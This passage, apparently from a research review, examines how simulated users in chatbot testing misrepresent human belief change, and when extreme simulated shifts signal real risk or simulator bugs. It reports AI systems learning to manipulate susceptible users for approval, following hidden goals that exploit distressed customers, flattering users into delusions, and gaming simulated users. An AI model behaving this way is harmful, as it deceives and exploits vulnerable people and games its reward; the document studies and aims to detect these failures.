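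| The same rates with fewer susceptible users | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.0196 | No |
| Accurate targeting of one user in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.000008 | 0.005 | No |

When 2% of users are susceptible, the exploit loses reward if used on everyone but gains reward if targeted accurately. A policy can therefore look harmless on average and still harm a minority. The fourth row suggests that the chatbot in the identical-openings test would have had to become more selective if only 2% of users had been gameable. Williams and colleagues also expected its rates to change with the mix of users.

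If only one user in 100,000 is susceptible, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.00008, or one mistake in 12,500 ordinary users, for targeting to be worthwhile. A chatbot is unlikely to be that accurate after one message, though it might come closer over weeks of conversation. With the hit and false-alarm rates in the second row, targeting is not worthwhile when fewer than about six users in 1,000 are susceptible.

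The size of the belief shift affects this calculation mainly through g. If a drastic change of belief turns an occasional user into someone who talks to the chatbot all day, that user may be worth 100 times as much to the policy. With g = 100, targeting susceptible users is worthwhile even if they are only one in 100,000, as long as the false-alarm rate stays below 0.008. Capping belief shifts in the simulation lowers g, while simulating users whose beliefs change too easily raises it.

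An incentive to manipulate susceptible users also has no effect on a policy that never encounters any in training. If one user in 100,000 is susceptible, the 76,800 therapy-like situations that Williams and colleagues generated would contain fewer than one such user on average. A tester can add more so that the policy can learn from them. But the policy may then learn an exploit that would reduce its reward among real users, so the tester has to redo the calculation with a realistic share of susceptible users (p).

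### Simulated voters and anxious customers

Later work has extended these tests to audiences and newer models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who chose between pairs of messages, and the models trained on the winning messages.

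Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the worst case, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Disinformation fell in the other two comparisons, which both involved social media posts by the second model. One model's misrepresentation of products rose by 57% while its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Training for approval often increased dishonesty, but the audience may have been rewarding something else.

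El and Zou also tested their trained model on real people, which most of these studies don't do. Shown pairs of product descriptions, people chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, and the simulated audience had preferred that model at almost the same rate, about 56%. This is encouraging for simulated approval, but it covers one model and one task, and nobody tested whether the descriptions changed what people believed. The design also can't reproduce the 2% result, because a message had to win over a majority of the simulated audience, and a pitch that pleased only one person in 20 would have lost.

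*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models will target vulnerable people without being specially trained to. In the study, 15 models each played a company's chat assistant, with an instruction hidden from the customer to steer them toward one of two options. In one example, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no instruction, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

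Fourteen of the models followed the hidden goal. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or money problems to push the goal. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who said money was no issue, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

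Jiang and colleagues did not train the models on reward, so these results don't show the effect of an incentive. They do make high hit rates more plausible, because most models adjusted their pressure after one sentence from a customer. But the models did not exploit every weakness. They gave slightly fewer exploitative replies to people who admitted knowing little about the subject than to people who claimed some knowledge.

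Other tests use simulated users to grade chatbots rather than to train them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, in which one language model plays a user and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. The 30 opening prompts cover subjects such as mania, conspiracies and AI consciousness. Another model then grades the chatbot on whether it pushes back, flatters or reinforces delusions. The grades cover what the chatbot writes, not how far the simulated user's beliefs moved.

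### A rational user who still spirals

The simulated users in most of these studies have a built-in weakness. For example, the user in Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spirals reasons perfectly except that it trusts the chatbot.

The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe and starts out 50% confident that they are. In each round, she voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. When it replies impartially, it reports one at random, and when it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary.

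If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing that way. If they are dangerous, the chance is 2/5. A rational user who takes the chatbot to be impartial therefore multiplies her odds by

(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

in the direction of each message. One message that vaccines are dangerous takes her belief in the danger from 50% to 60%, and a second takes it to 69%. She is now more likely to voice that opinion again, and a sycophantic chatbot will confirm it again. Once she has received 12 more messages for the danger than against it, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and her belief is just over 99%. That is past the threshold at which Chandra and colleagues count a spiral as catastrophic.

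The simulation ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Simulated users almost never became 99% certain of the false answer with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

Two remedies reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them. A chatbot that could only report true facts still caused some spirals by choosing which ones to report. Users who knew the chatbot might be flattering them spiraled much less often, and very heavy flattery was easier for them to detect. When the researchers combined the remedies, the truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to notice.

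A simulated user who goes from 50% to 99% in a dozen exchanges may therefore not be a simulator artifact. The model can coherently explain such a jump without assuming that the person is gullible by nature. But Chandra and colleagues write that they chose the parameters arbitrarily, within a range that seemed plausible. They say the general pattern doesn't depend strongly on those choices. The speed does depend on them. If the chances were 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, it would take 115 net messages to pass 99%, so nobody could spiral catastrophically in 100 rounds.

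A stubborn person who ignores whatever a chatbot says reasons worse than the ideal reasoner but can't spiral, so the ideal reasoner isn't quite the upper limit on real people's resistance that Chandra and colleagues take it to be. The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, and she treats each message as fresh evidence even when it repeats an earlier point. Each assumption probably makes a spiral more likely than it would be for many real users.

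Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, turn the same idea into a model with a tipping point. The tipping point depends on the feedback strength a, which is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. In the simplest version, the user's belief returns to 50% whenever a is below 1, so a tester who chose 0.9 would see no lasting change. At a = 1.5, the belief settles at about 84% on one side or the other, and only strong outside evidence can shift it. The paper doesn't estimate a from data on real people.

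*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits a model to real chat logs from people who developed delusions. In these logs, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). This supports the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues assume, although a good fit doesn't prove that the chatbots' messages caused the users' beliefs. The logs also can't be used to estimate p, the share of all users who are susceptible, because everyone in the sample developed delusions.

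## How well simulated users reproduce human belief change

Many tests use a language model to simulate the user without specifying how far a message should move the user's beliefs, so the belief shifts depend on the model's default behavior. In 2026, several teams compared such simulated users with people who had read the same messages or done the same tasks.

### Belief ratings after every message

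Most persuasion experiments ask for people's opinions only before and after a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a method that also asks during the conversation. American participants rated a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the other side, usually for four turns, and participants rated the claim again after each of its messages. The study covers 255 conversations, each with a different person.

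A clustering program sorted 84 participants into two groups. The 44 people in the first group moved by an average of 4 points. The 40 in the second moved sharply at first, then drifted partway back, ending an average of 44 points from where they started. The average for all 84 was about 23 points, which describes neither group well. But this kind of program would produce two groups even if people varied smoothly, and Moore and colleagues say they need more data to distinguish finer patterns.

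A shift of 44 points is almost as large as the jump from 50 to 95 in the tester's example, so a jump that large is not necessarily a simulator artifact, at least on debating topics that many people have hardly thought about. People may hold their political views more firmly.

The team then built three simulated users. The first was a language model that was given only the person's starting opinion. The second was also given a description of the person's related beliefs in its prompt. The third used a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the probability of the others. For example, if this user comes to believe that short videos damage attention, it also becomes more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims, fixed equations adjust the linked beliefs, and a language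 model writes a reply that matches the updated beliefs.

To compare them, another language model, GPT-5.4, read 50 conversations of each kind along with the belief ratings, and scored how human the target of the persuasion seemed, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian network scored 81, real people 80 and the plainly prompted model about 64. The one-point lead over real people is within the noise. The score measures how plausible the behavior looks to one language model, not whether simulated users changed their beliefs as much as real people would have.

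A second test started each simulated user with the beliefs of one of 76 people and compared the result with real outcomes for other people who had begun with similar beliefs. The average error was 14.3 points for the Bayesian network and 14.5 for both prompted models, so the prompted models predicted outcomes almost as well even though they had looked much less human. Moore and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a conclusion.

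Using one real person to predict another gave a slightly larger error, 15.1 points. But a simulated user can have a smaller error than a real person without being more realistic, because it stays near the middle, where few real people may be. For example, if three people end at 20, 50 and 80, someone who always guesses 50 misses by 20 points on average, while someone who uses one of the three to predict another misses by 40.

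The prompted models did worst when the "persuader" just repeated one sentence stating that the claim was true, or that it was false. The plainly prompted user moved about 8 points further than it did for GPT-5's arguments, and the second prompted user about 10 points further, while the Bayesian network moved 7 points less. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plainly prompted user's belief ended at 3 out of 100 after GPT-5's arguments, but at 92 after the repeated sentence. The team didn't try the sentence on people, but an 89-point difference is almost certainly a simulator artifact. A policy trained on such a user could learn to repeat itself instead of arguing.

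### Realistic starting opinions

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched each simulated user to one real person. In their July study, 391 British participants gave their opinions on basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and answered again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated every participant. The models received the same comments, along with each person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and real starting opinion.

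Five of the six models showed no systematic error in either direction, but their predictions for individuals can still be wrong, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference from the participants, 0.01 points, but its predictions of individual final opinions were off by an average of 0.82 points. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, was off by an average of 0.64 points.

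Without people's starting opinions, all six models had to guess those as well, and all six failed. They produced too few people who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, so the final opinions were wrong too. Demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference.

People usually kept their opinions. Simulated participants changed theirs more often, but tended to move less when they did. The models reacted to the wrong cues, and their rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no correlation with people's rankings. The models were also too sensitive to the wording of the question. Gemini 3 Flash lowered its support for basic income by 0.54 points when the survey statement favored the policy and by 0.05 when it opposed the policy, while people shifted by similar amounts under both wordings.

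Pohl and colleagues warn that long simulations may suffer from "simulation drift", because each round starts from opinions that the model produced in the round before. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how much such errors can matter to a policy. The gap between its total reward with real users and with simulated ones is at most

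R × [Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ₍H₋₁₎]

Here R is the largest possible reward per turn, H is the number of turns, and each δ measures how much the simulated user's likely responses differ from a real user's at that turn. Early errors count for more because they affect every later turn. If δ is 0.01 at every turn, the limit on the gap is 0.1R for a four-turn conversation, or 2.5% of the most reward the policy could earn. For 40 turns it is 8.2R, or about 20%. The actual gap may be far smaller, but a simulated user that passes a four-message test could still predict weeks of conversation poorly.

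### Which arguments change a mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks that reply with a delta. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

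The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Half of these replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement was 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters 58.9% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.178. The weakest, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.079, or about 54% agreement.

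No model could have matched the posters perfectly. A poster may have ignored a good reply or changed their mind later in the discussion, and a delta can mark a small concession or a complete reversal. The models also had no information about the poster beyond the post. Still, 54% to 59% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some of the differences were systematic. Replies that brought in material from outside the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. Of the replies that relied on emotion alone, 42% had persuaded the poster, while the models accepted an average of 24%. There were only about 60 such replies. The models also gave too much weight to expertise and personal experience.

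### Errors in both directions

| Study | Simulated users | Size of belief shifts | Wrong cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Two prompted language models | Too large for empty messages | Bare repetition, and which side the persuader took |
| Moore and colleagues | Bayesian network | No clear error in either direction | Less affected by repetition or by the side taken |
| Pohl and colleagues | Six language models | Too frequent but too small | Choice of convincing comments, and for some models the wording of the question |
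| Chen, Chen and Li | Eight language models | Four gave in too easily, three resisted too much, one was balanced | Familiar content and credentials over new content and emotion |

The results differ partly because small changes in the set-up have large effects. When Chen, Chen and Li asked the models to predict the poster's reaction rather than play the poster, all eight became more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting about 80% of the replies to accepting about 20%, when the correct share was 50%. A tester therefore can't fix the problem with a single correction, such as halving every belief shift, because the right correction depends on the model and prompt.

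Language models do better at reproducing averages. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that they reproduced several regularities in how groups of people update beliefs. It did not test individuals, and it recommends using human data to estimate effect sizes. A review, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), reports that effects in large simulated replications correlate moderately to strongly with the human effects but are larger on average.

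### Simulated customers are too easy to please

The largest comparison of simulated users with people concerns customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a flight, and then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The same AI agent served both groups.

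The researchers combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four compare behavior, one compares how often the agent succeeded, and one compares the ratings that users gave afterward. The behavior scores use a formula that gives 100 when a simulated habit is exactly as common as the human one:

100 × 2 × (smaller rate) ÷ (sum of both rates)

49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. The best simulated user scored 76.0 on the whole index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

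Most simulated customers were too cooperative. They volunteered details that people held back, and they rarely lost their temper. The agent succeeded at up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers but only 63.6% with people. GPT-5.1 also rated the service more generously than people did, which matters when approval is the reward, as in the experiments where a chatbot learned to exploit user approval. In a small trial, prompting for realism with instructions based on the study's findings made some habits more human but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

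The study doesn't measure belief shifts, and its human participants were role-playing too. But the same tendency to go along with whatever the other side proposes could make a simulated customer too agreeable and a simulated voter too easy to persuade.

### Detecting user-simulator hacking

A policy can learn to exploit such habits. To check for this, a team can train the policy with simulated user A, save copies at regular intervals, and test each copy on both A and a different simulated user, B. If later copies score higher on A but lower on B, the policy has learned something that works only on A.

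Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *LOGIGEN* and call the problem "user-simulator hacking". They trained an AI agent on service tasks with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They set the customer's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to 0.1 in one run, making its replies very predictable, and to 1.0 in the other.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward in training, and faster, than the agent trained on more varied replies. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the first agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its score stayed high throughout. The second agent's score with GPT-4.1 did not fall sharply and eventually passed the first agent's.

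In this case the simulated customer probably responded to the wrong cues. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent found phrasings that drew extra hints from the simulated customer, although the scores alone can't confirm that. They measured the loss of skill with a second language model, not with people.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, also tested simulator-trained assistants on people. They trained one general-purpose assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots. Training raised the first assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it was tested with its own training partner, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 when it was tested with the fine-tuned user. The gain disappeared when 283 people tried the assistants on writing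 tasks. They preferred the first assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one.

Swapping the simulated user therefore exposed only part of the problem, since the swap test still showed a 12-point improvement that people didn't notice. One possible reason is that the same language models graded the assistant during training and in the swap test. Simulated users may also share flaws. Chen, Chen and Li found that their eight models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, and swapping A for B won't reveal a flaw they share. Repeating a single sentence, as in PersuasionTrace, is a useful extra check because it doesn't require a second simulated user.

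Swapping simulators can also raise a false alarm. If simulator A includes a realistic susceptible user and simulator B doesn't, a policy that exploits this user will do well with A and badly with B, just as it would if it were exploiting a bug in A.

### The average person and the rare one

None of these comparisons shows whether a simulated population contains the right number of susceptible users. If one person in 1,000 moves 90 points, a simulation that predicts the other 999 perfectly but leaves this person unmoved has an average error of only 0.09 points. It would easily outperform every simulated user described above but would be useless for finding a policy that exploits that one person.

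Language models are especially likely to leave such people out because their answers vary too little. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examines one large dataset in which the typical spread of a model's answers was about half that of people's. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a study of "digital twins", models meant to imitate particular people. On new material, the twins' answers correlated at only about 0.20 with the real people's and tended toward the population average.

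A simulation can match people's average belief shift and still miss most of the extreme shifts if its spread is too narrow. Suppose people's shifts follow a bell curve with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 20. About 2,300 people in 100,000 would then move 50 points or more. In a simulation with the same average but half the standard deviation, only about three in 100,000 would. This example is only an illustration, because real belief shifts may not follow a bell curve and the finding in *Item-Mean Surrogates* concerns answers rather than shifts.

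Adding more simulated users doesn't solve this. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), the mismatch with the human population shrank as the number of simulated people grew, then leveled off well above zero. A higher temperature may not help much either. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found that even at a temperature of 1.0, one model gave the same rating every time in some conditions of a language experiment.

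Even if random variation produced the right number of large jumps, it would spread them across all simulated users instead of concentrating them in susceptible ones. A susceptible person should react strongly again and again, so a policy can learn to recognize them. If every simulated user has the same 2% chance of a large jump after any message, the policy has no susceptible users to target.

To validate the extremes, a tester would have to check whether the same share of real and simulated users moves past, say, 50 points, and whether the same messages move them.

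### Data on susceptible people

Such a comparison requires the messages and belief ratings from real susceptible people before, during and after they receive them. As with the case records, researchers would also need data on similar people who didn't change. If one person in 1,000 is susceptible, a random sample would have to include about 100,000 people to find 100 of them.

Researchers can't ethically recruit people who are prone to delusions and give half of them a flattering chatbot. The experiment would risk causing the harm it was meant to measure, and participants who lost touch with reality might no longer be able to decide freely whether to continue. Stopping early would protect them but would also prevent researchers from measuring the largest changes in belief.

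Simulation avoids exposing vulnerable people to harm, as *AI Psychosis* (2026) points out. The paper's simulated conversations draw on old Reddit posts, and it describes them as stress tests that do not faithfully reproduce what happens to real users. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) bases its 30 simulated users on 40 published sources about people who developed or deepened delusions while using chatbots. Ten of the simulated users become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, 11 believe it is sentient or godlike, and nine believe they have a divine mission or are uncovering hidden truths. Drawing on these sources makes the life stories more realistic, but published accounts presumably seldom record how much each message changed the person's beliefs.

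Real chat logs would help more. *DelusionEval* (2026) lists six earlier evaluations of how chatbots handle delusions and notes that none used real conversations. Studying logs from people who have already developed delusions, as *The Dynamics of Delusion* does, exposes nobody to new harm. But people's messages to a chatbot are not belief ratings, and many people may refuse to share such private conversations.

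Researchers could also study large belief shifts that do people no harm. Some participants in the trials where chatbots argue against conspiracy theories presumably give up their theory altogether, and researchers could test them again on other topics. But the results would be a poor guide to who falls for flattery, because someone who changes their mind when shown good evidence may be hard to fool.

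## Whether rare real cases justify large simulated belief shifts

Researchers have very little message-by-message data on susceptible people, so a tester who sees a simulated user change drastically has no real person to compare it with. The tester could allow such shifts, because some people do change that much. Or the tester could exclude them by capping how far a simulated user's beliefs can move or by discarding conversations in which they move too far.

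### The argument for allowing large shifts

1. Some people's beliefs change drastically. Court files, public inquiries and chat logs document this.
2. Training steers a policy toward the users who yield the most reward, even if they are few. Published simulations show this, but no experiment with real users does.
3. A limit set at the average person's response removes those users from the test. This is an inference and mostly a matter of arithmetic.
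4. Such a limit can therefore hide an incentive to exploit the people most at risk.

The evidence for drastic belief change now goes beyond news stories. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed the logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The paper also cites a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. But Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions, so their sample can't show how common delusions are. They also classified messages instead of measuring beliefs, so nobody knows exactly how far each person's beliefs moved.

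The main evidence for the claim about training is the chatbot that learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened when these users made up a smaller share. When the clues to a user's type were subtle, the chatbot had difficulty telling users apart after one message but not after two.

A skeptic can reply that a policy learns only the exploits it happens to try. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but training became so unstable that harmful behavior did not increase much beyond what one or two turns had produced. Their 2024 method might not have been able to learn a spiral that takes forty sessions. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves.

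A policy may not need to plan that far ahead. If flattery earns a little extra reward in every session, a policy that maximizes only the reward for its next reply will keep flattering, and the effects may add up. The chat logs offer some support for this. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. A company that rewarded long conversations might therefore reward such messages almost immediately. These are correlations, however, and people who were already absorbed may have both talked longer and prompted such messages from the chatbot.

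Suppose a message shifts the beliefs of 999 people by 5 points and one person's by 45, for an average of 5.04. Capping simulated shifts at 10 points changes nothing for the 999 but cuts the other person's shift to 10. If people reply more often only after a shift of 30 points, the test will show no increase in replies, although the real person would reply more often.

This counts against a tight cap, but not against every cap. In the PersuasionTrace experiments by Moore and colleagues, 40 of 84 people moved by an average of 44 points in a single conversation. A cap based on the largest shifts in such data would be much looser than one based on the average. A per-session limit would also still allow slow change, since moving from 50 to 95 over forty sessions takes only about 1.1 points per session.

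### The argument for excluding them

1. Most measured effects on beliefs are small. Published experiments support this.
2. Drastic changes in real people usually take weeks or months, draw on several influences and often build on earlier leanings. Case records support this, though they are few and investigators chose them for how they ended.
3. A simulated user who converts in one session is therefore more likely to be a simulator artifact than an accurate copy of a person. This is an inference.
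4. False alarms waste effort and discredit the tests. This is also an inference, and nobody seems to have measured it.
5. Testers should therefore exclude such conversions.

The eight-week experiment in hidden persuasion is the best evidence that everyday influence is weak. Velez and colleagues also surveyed participants in seven of those weeks and found no clear sign that the effect grew, which counts against the idea that small influences accumulate.

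However, participants had very little exposure to the chatbot's arguments. Basic income came up in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when the chatbot argued for it and 1.8 when it argued against it. The 19 people in the chat logs exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each with their chatbots. An experiment with two or three passing remarks is weak evidence about what that much conversation can do.

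The same experiment weakens the assumption that fast change is suspicious. One open conversation moved people about ten times as far as the eight weeks did, so concentrated attention seems to matter more than the number of weeks. A case that took three months may have depended on a few intense evenings, but the records aren't detailed enough to show it.

Whether a one-session conversion is probably an artifact depends on the belief. The people who moved 44 points were discussing topics on which few have firm views, and even they later moved partway back. Velez and colleagues found that the open conversation moved people with strong opinions less, if anything, although this result depended on the statistical model. A 45-point jump on school uniforms is therefore believable. It is much harder to believe in a moderate who jumps 45 points toward the far right, stays there and replies three times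 as often from then on. The lasting change in behavior is stronger evidence of a bug than the size of the jump.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the tester does next. If every large shift fails the policy automatically, a buggy simulated user could block a harmless product. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* is milder and treats a large departure from its "safe shifts" as a reason to investigate. A second check takes a few hours, which is worthwhile if the alternative is to miss a real exploit. Missed failures can also discredit a test. Zhou and colleagues warn that overly cooperative simulated users create an "easy mode" that makes AI agents look more competent than they are.

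The argument for allowing large shifts shows that tests need some extreme users, but it doesn't justify every extreme response. There is also good reason to distrust fast conversions, as the argument for excluding them shows, but that doesn't justify discarding them without reading them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the test is for.

### Two purposes of a test

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars in simulation face a similar problem, because the failures they care about are rare. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three validation tasks. Each starts from a safety rule, such as that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

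- Falsification is the search for any sequence of events, however unlikely, that makes the system break the rule.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable sequence that does so.
- Failure probability estimation calculates how often the system would break the rule in real use.

If x is a sequence of events and p(x) is its probability, the third task is to calculate

P(failure) = sum of p(x) over every x that makes the system break the rule

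Falsification doesn't depend on p(x), the probability of the case being tested. One storm that brings down an autopilot is enough to show that it can fail, even if such a storm comes once in a thousand years. But if most of the tests were run in storms, a 30% failure rate doesn't measure the risk of flying.

The survey does not cover chatbots, but if its approach were applied to them, x would be a user's sequence of reactions, and the rule might be that the chatbot never encourages a delusion. A tester can legitimately use an extreme user to learn whether a policy would exploit a weakness if it existed, but has to give that user a realistic weight when estimating how often harm would occur. In most-likely failure analysis, the tester would look for the least unusual user whom the policy exploits. A policy that exploits people who move 20 points in a month is probably a more urgent problem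 than one that exploits only people who move 90 points in a day.

Even a simulated user meant as a probe has to react in ways a real person could, or the test is wasted. Corso and colleagues mention a similar restriction in driving simulations, where one method penalizes simulated drivers who break traffic laws. If a car fails only when another car behaves absurdly, the failure isn't useful to find.

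The comparison with engineering fails in one respect, because the survey assumes that the system stays fixed during testing, whereas a policy in training can learn exploits from extreme users that it would never have learned from real people. Adding extreme users after training avoids this, but it shows only how the finished policy treats them, not whether it would have learned to exploit them from a realistic population.

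*DelusionEval*, for example, tests chatbots with real people's words. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and had newer chatbots answer each of the user's messages in turn. Longer histories made several harmful behaviors more common, so a test with short conversations would have underestimated the problem. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

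But these rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose harmful stretches of conversation. In the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o, 86.2% of replies in the relevant stretches showed delusion-linked behavior. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the figure was 50.3%. They had expected a drop, since they had picked conversations that went badly. The users in these histories also can't react to the new replies, so the method can't measure a belief shift or show whether harmful replies would earn more reward.

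One test can both find failures and estimate their probability if the tester keeps track of the weights. According to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), a search designed to estimate the probability of failure also finds individual failures and the most likely one. A tester who deletes extreme users can't do this, because missing results can't be weighted later.

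### Four conditions for keeping a large shift

Before keeping a simulated user's large belief shift, a tester can check four things:

- **How common such users are.** This determines their weight in an estimate. A rare user can still be a useful probe.
- **How long the change takes.** The tester can compare the number of days and messages with documented cases.
- **Whether each step is plausible.** A large total can come from many ordinary steps or from one that no known person has taken.
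- **Whether the triggering content resembles what moves real people.** A policy that wins by other means has probably found a bug.

These conditions follow from the case records and from comparisons of simulated users with people, but no published standard combines them. Rarity alone is never a reason to discard a simulated user. Failing one of the other three checks suggests an artifact, and the simulated user isn't useful for either purpose until the tester has investigated the failure.

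Two invented transcripts illustrate the conditions. In the first, a simulated user's belief that the government is poisoning the water supply starts at 15 out of 100. The chatbot writes "copper ladders forget Tuesday". The user's belief jumps to 90, and they answer every message from then on.

In the second, a simulated user's belief in the claim "I have discovered a new law of physics" starts at 5 out of 100. The chatbot praises the idea, explains away objections and predicts fame. After forty sessions over ten weeks, the user's belief reaches 90.

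### The nonsense phrase

No case on record resembles the first transcript, where the belief change takes one message. The fastest documented cases took weeks. This doesn't prove that such rapid changes never happen, but there is no evidence that they do.

The step is also implausible. If the scale is a probability, a move from 15% to 90% multiplies the odds by 51. In the model of delusional spirals by Chandra and colleagues, one message multiplies a rational user's odds by 1.5, so the simulated user would have to give four meaningless words as much weight as about ten consistent pieces of evidence.

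Recommended content that repeats a claim can exploit a known flaw in simulated users. When Moore and colleagues compared six persuaders, the one that only repeated the claim ranked first against one prompted language model, second against the other, and last against the Bayesian network, which was the more lifelike target. A policy trained to persuade the prompted models could easily learn to write slogans or nonsense.

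The best defense of the transcript is that context can give meaning to odd words. Some people in the chat logs devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next, and a phrase that looked like nonsense to a tester might have strongly affected them. The jump would be worth re-examining if the simulated user had such a history with the phrase, but otherwise it is almost certainly an artifact of the simulation.

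The tester can confirm this by paraphrasing the phrase or by swapping in another simulated user, which is how Zeng and colleagues caught an agent exploiting its simulated customer. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) used a different check. A policy wrote plans for acting within simulated systems of rules, and a simulator scored them. The researchers then showed the policy 441 pairs of plans, with one successful plan in each pair, and asked which the simulator would prefer. The policy could not reliably tell, which they take as evidence that it had not simply learned the simulator's preferences. This evidence is limited, because a policy may exploit a quirk without being able to identify it when asked.

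Once the tester has confirmed the bug, they should fix the simulated user and rerun the test. Keeping the result as a probe would show only that the policy takes whatever reward is available, as it is trained to do.

### The forty-session spiral

The second transcript resembles documented cases, so the rate is above zero, though nobody knows by how much.

Forty sessions in ten weeks is not unusually fast. The 19 people in the chat logs averaged about 250 conversations each, and some exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. But the typical conversation had 14 messages, and forty sessions of that length would total only 560. A spiral of 560 short messages would be quick compared with the real logs, so the tester should also check how long the simulated sessions were.

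The user gains an average of only 2.1 points per session. This raises the odds by about 14%, less than a single message raises them in the model by Chandra and colleagues. But the effects of real persuasion fade, and a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible total if the simulation leaves this out. If this user's belief faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, each of the four sessions a week would have to add about 5.3 points to reach the same total.

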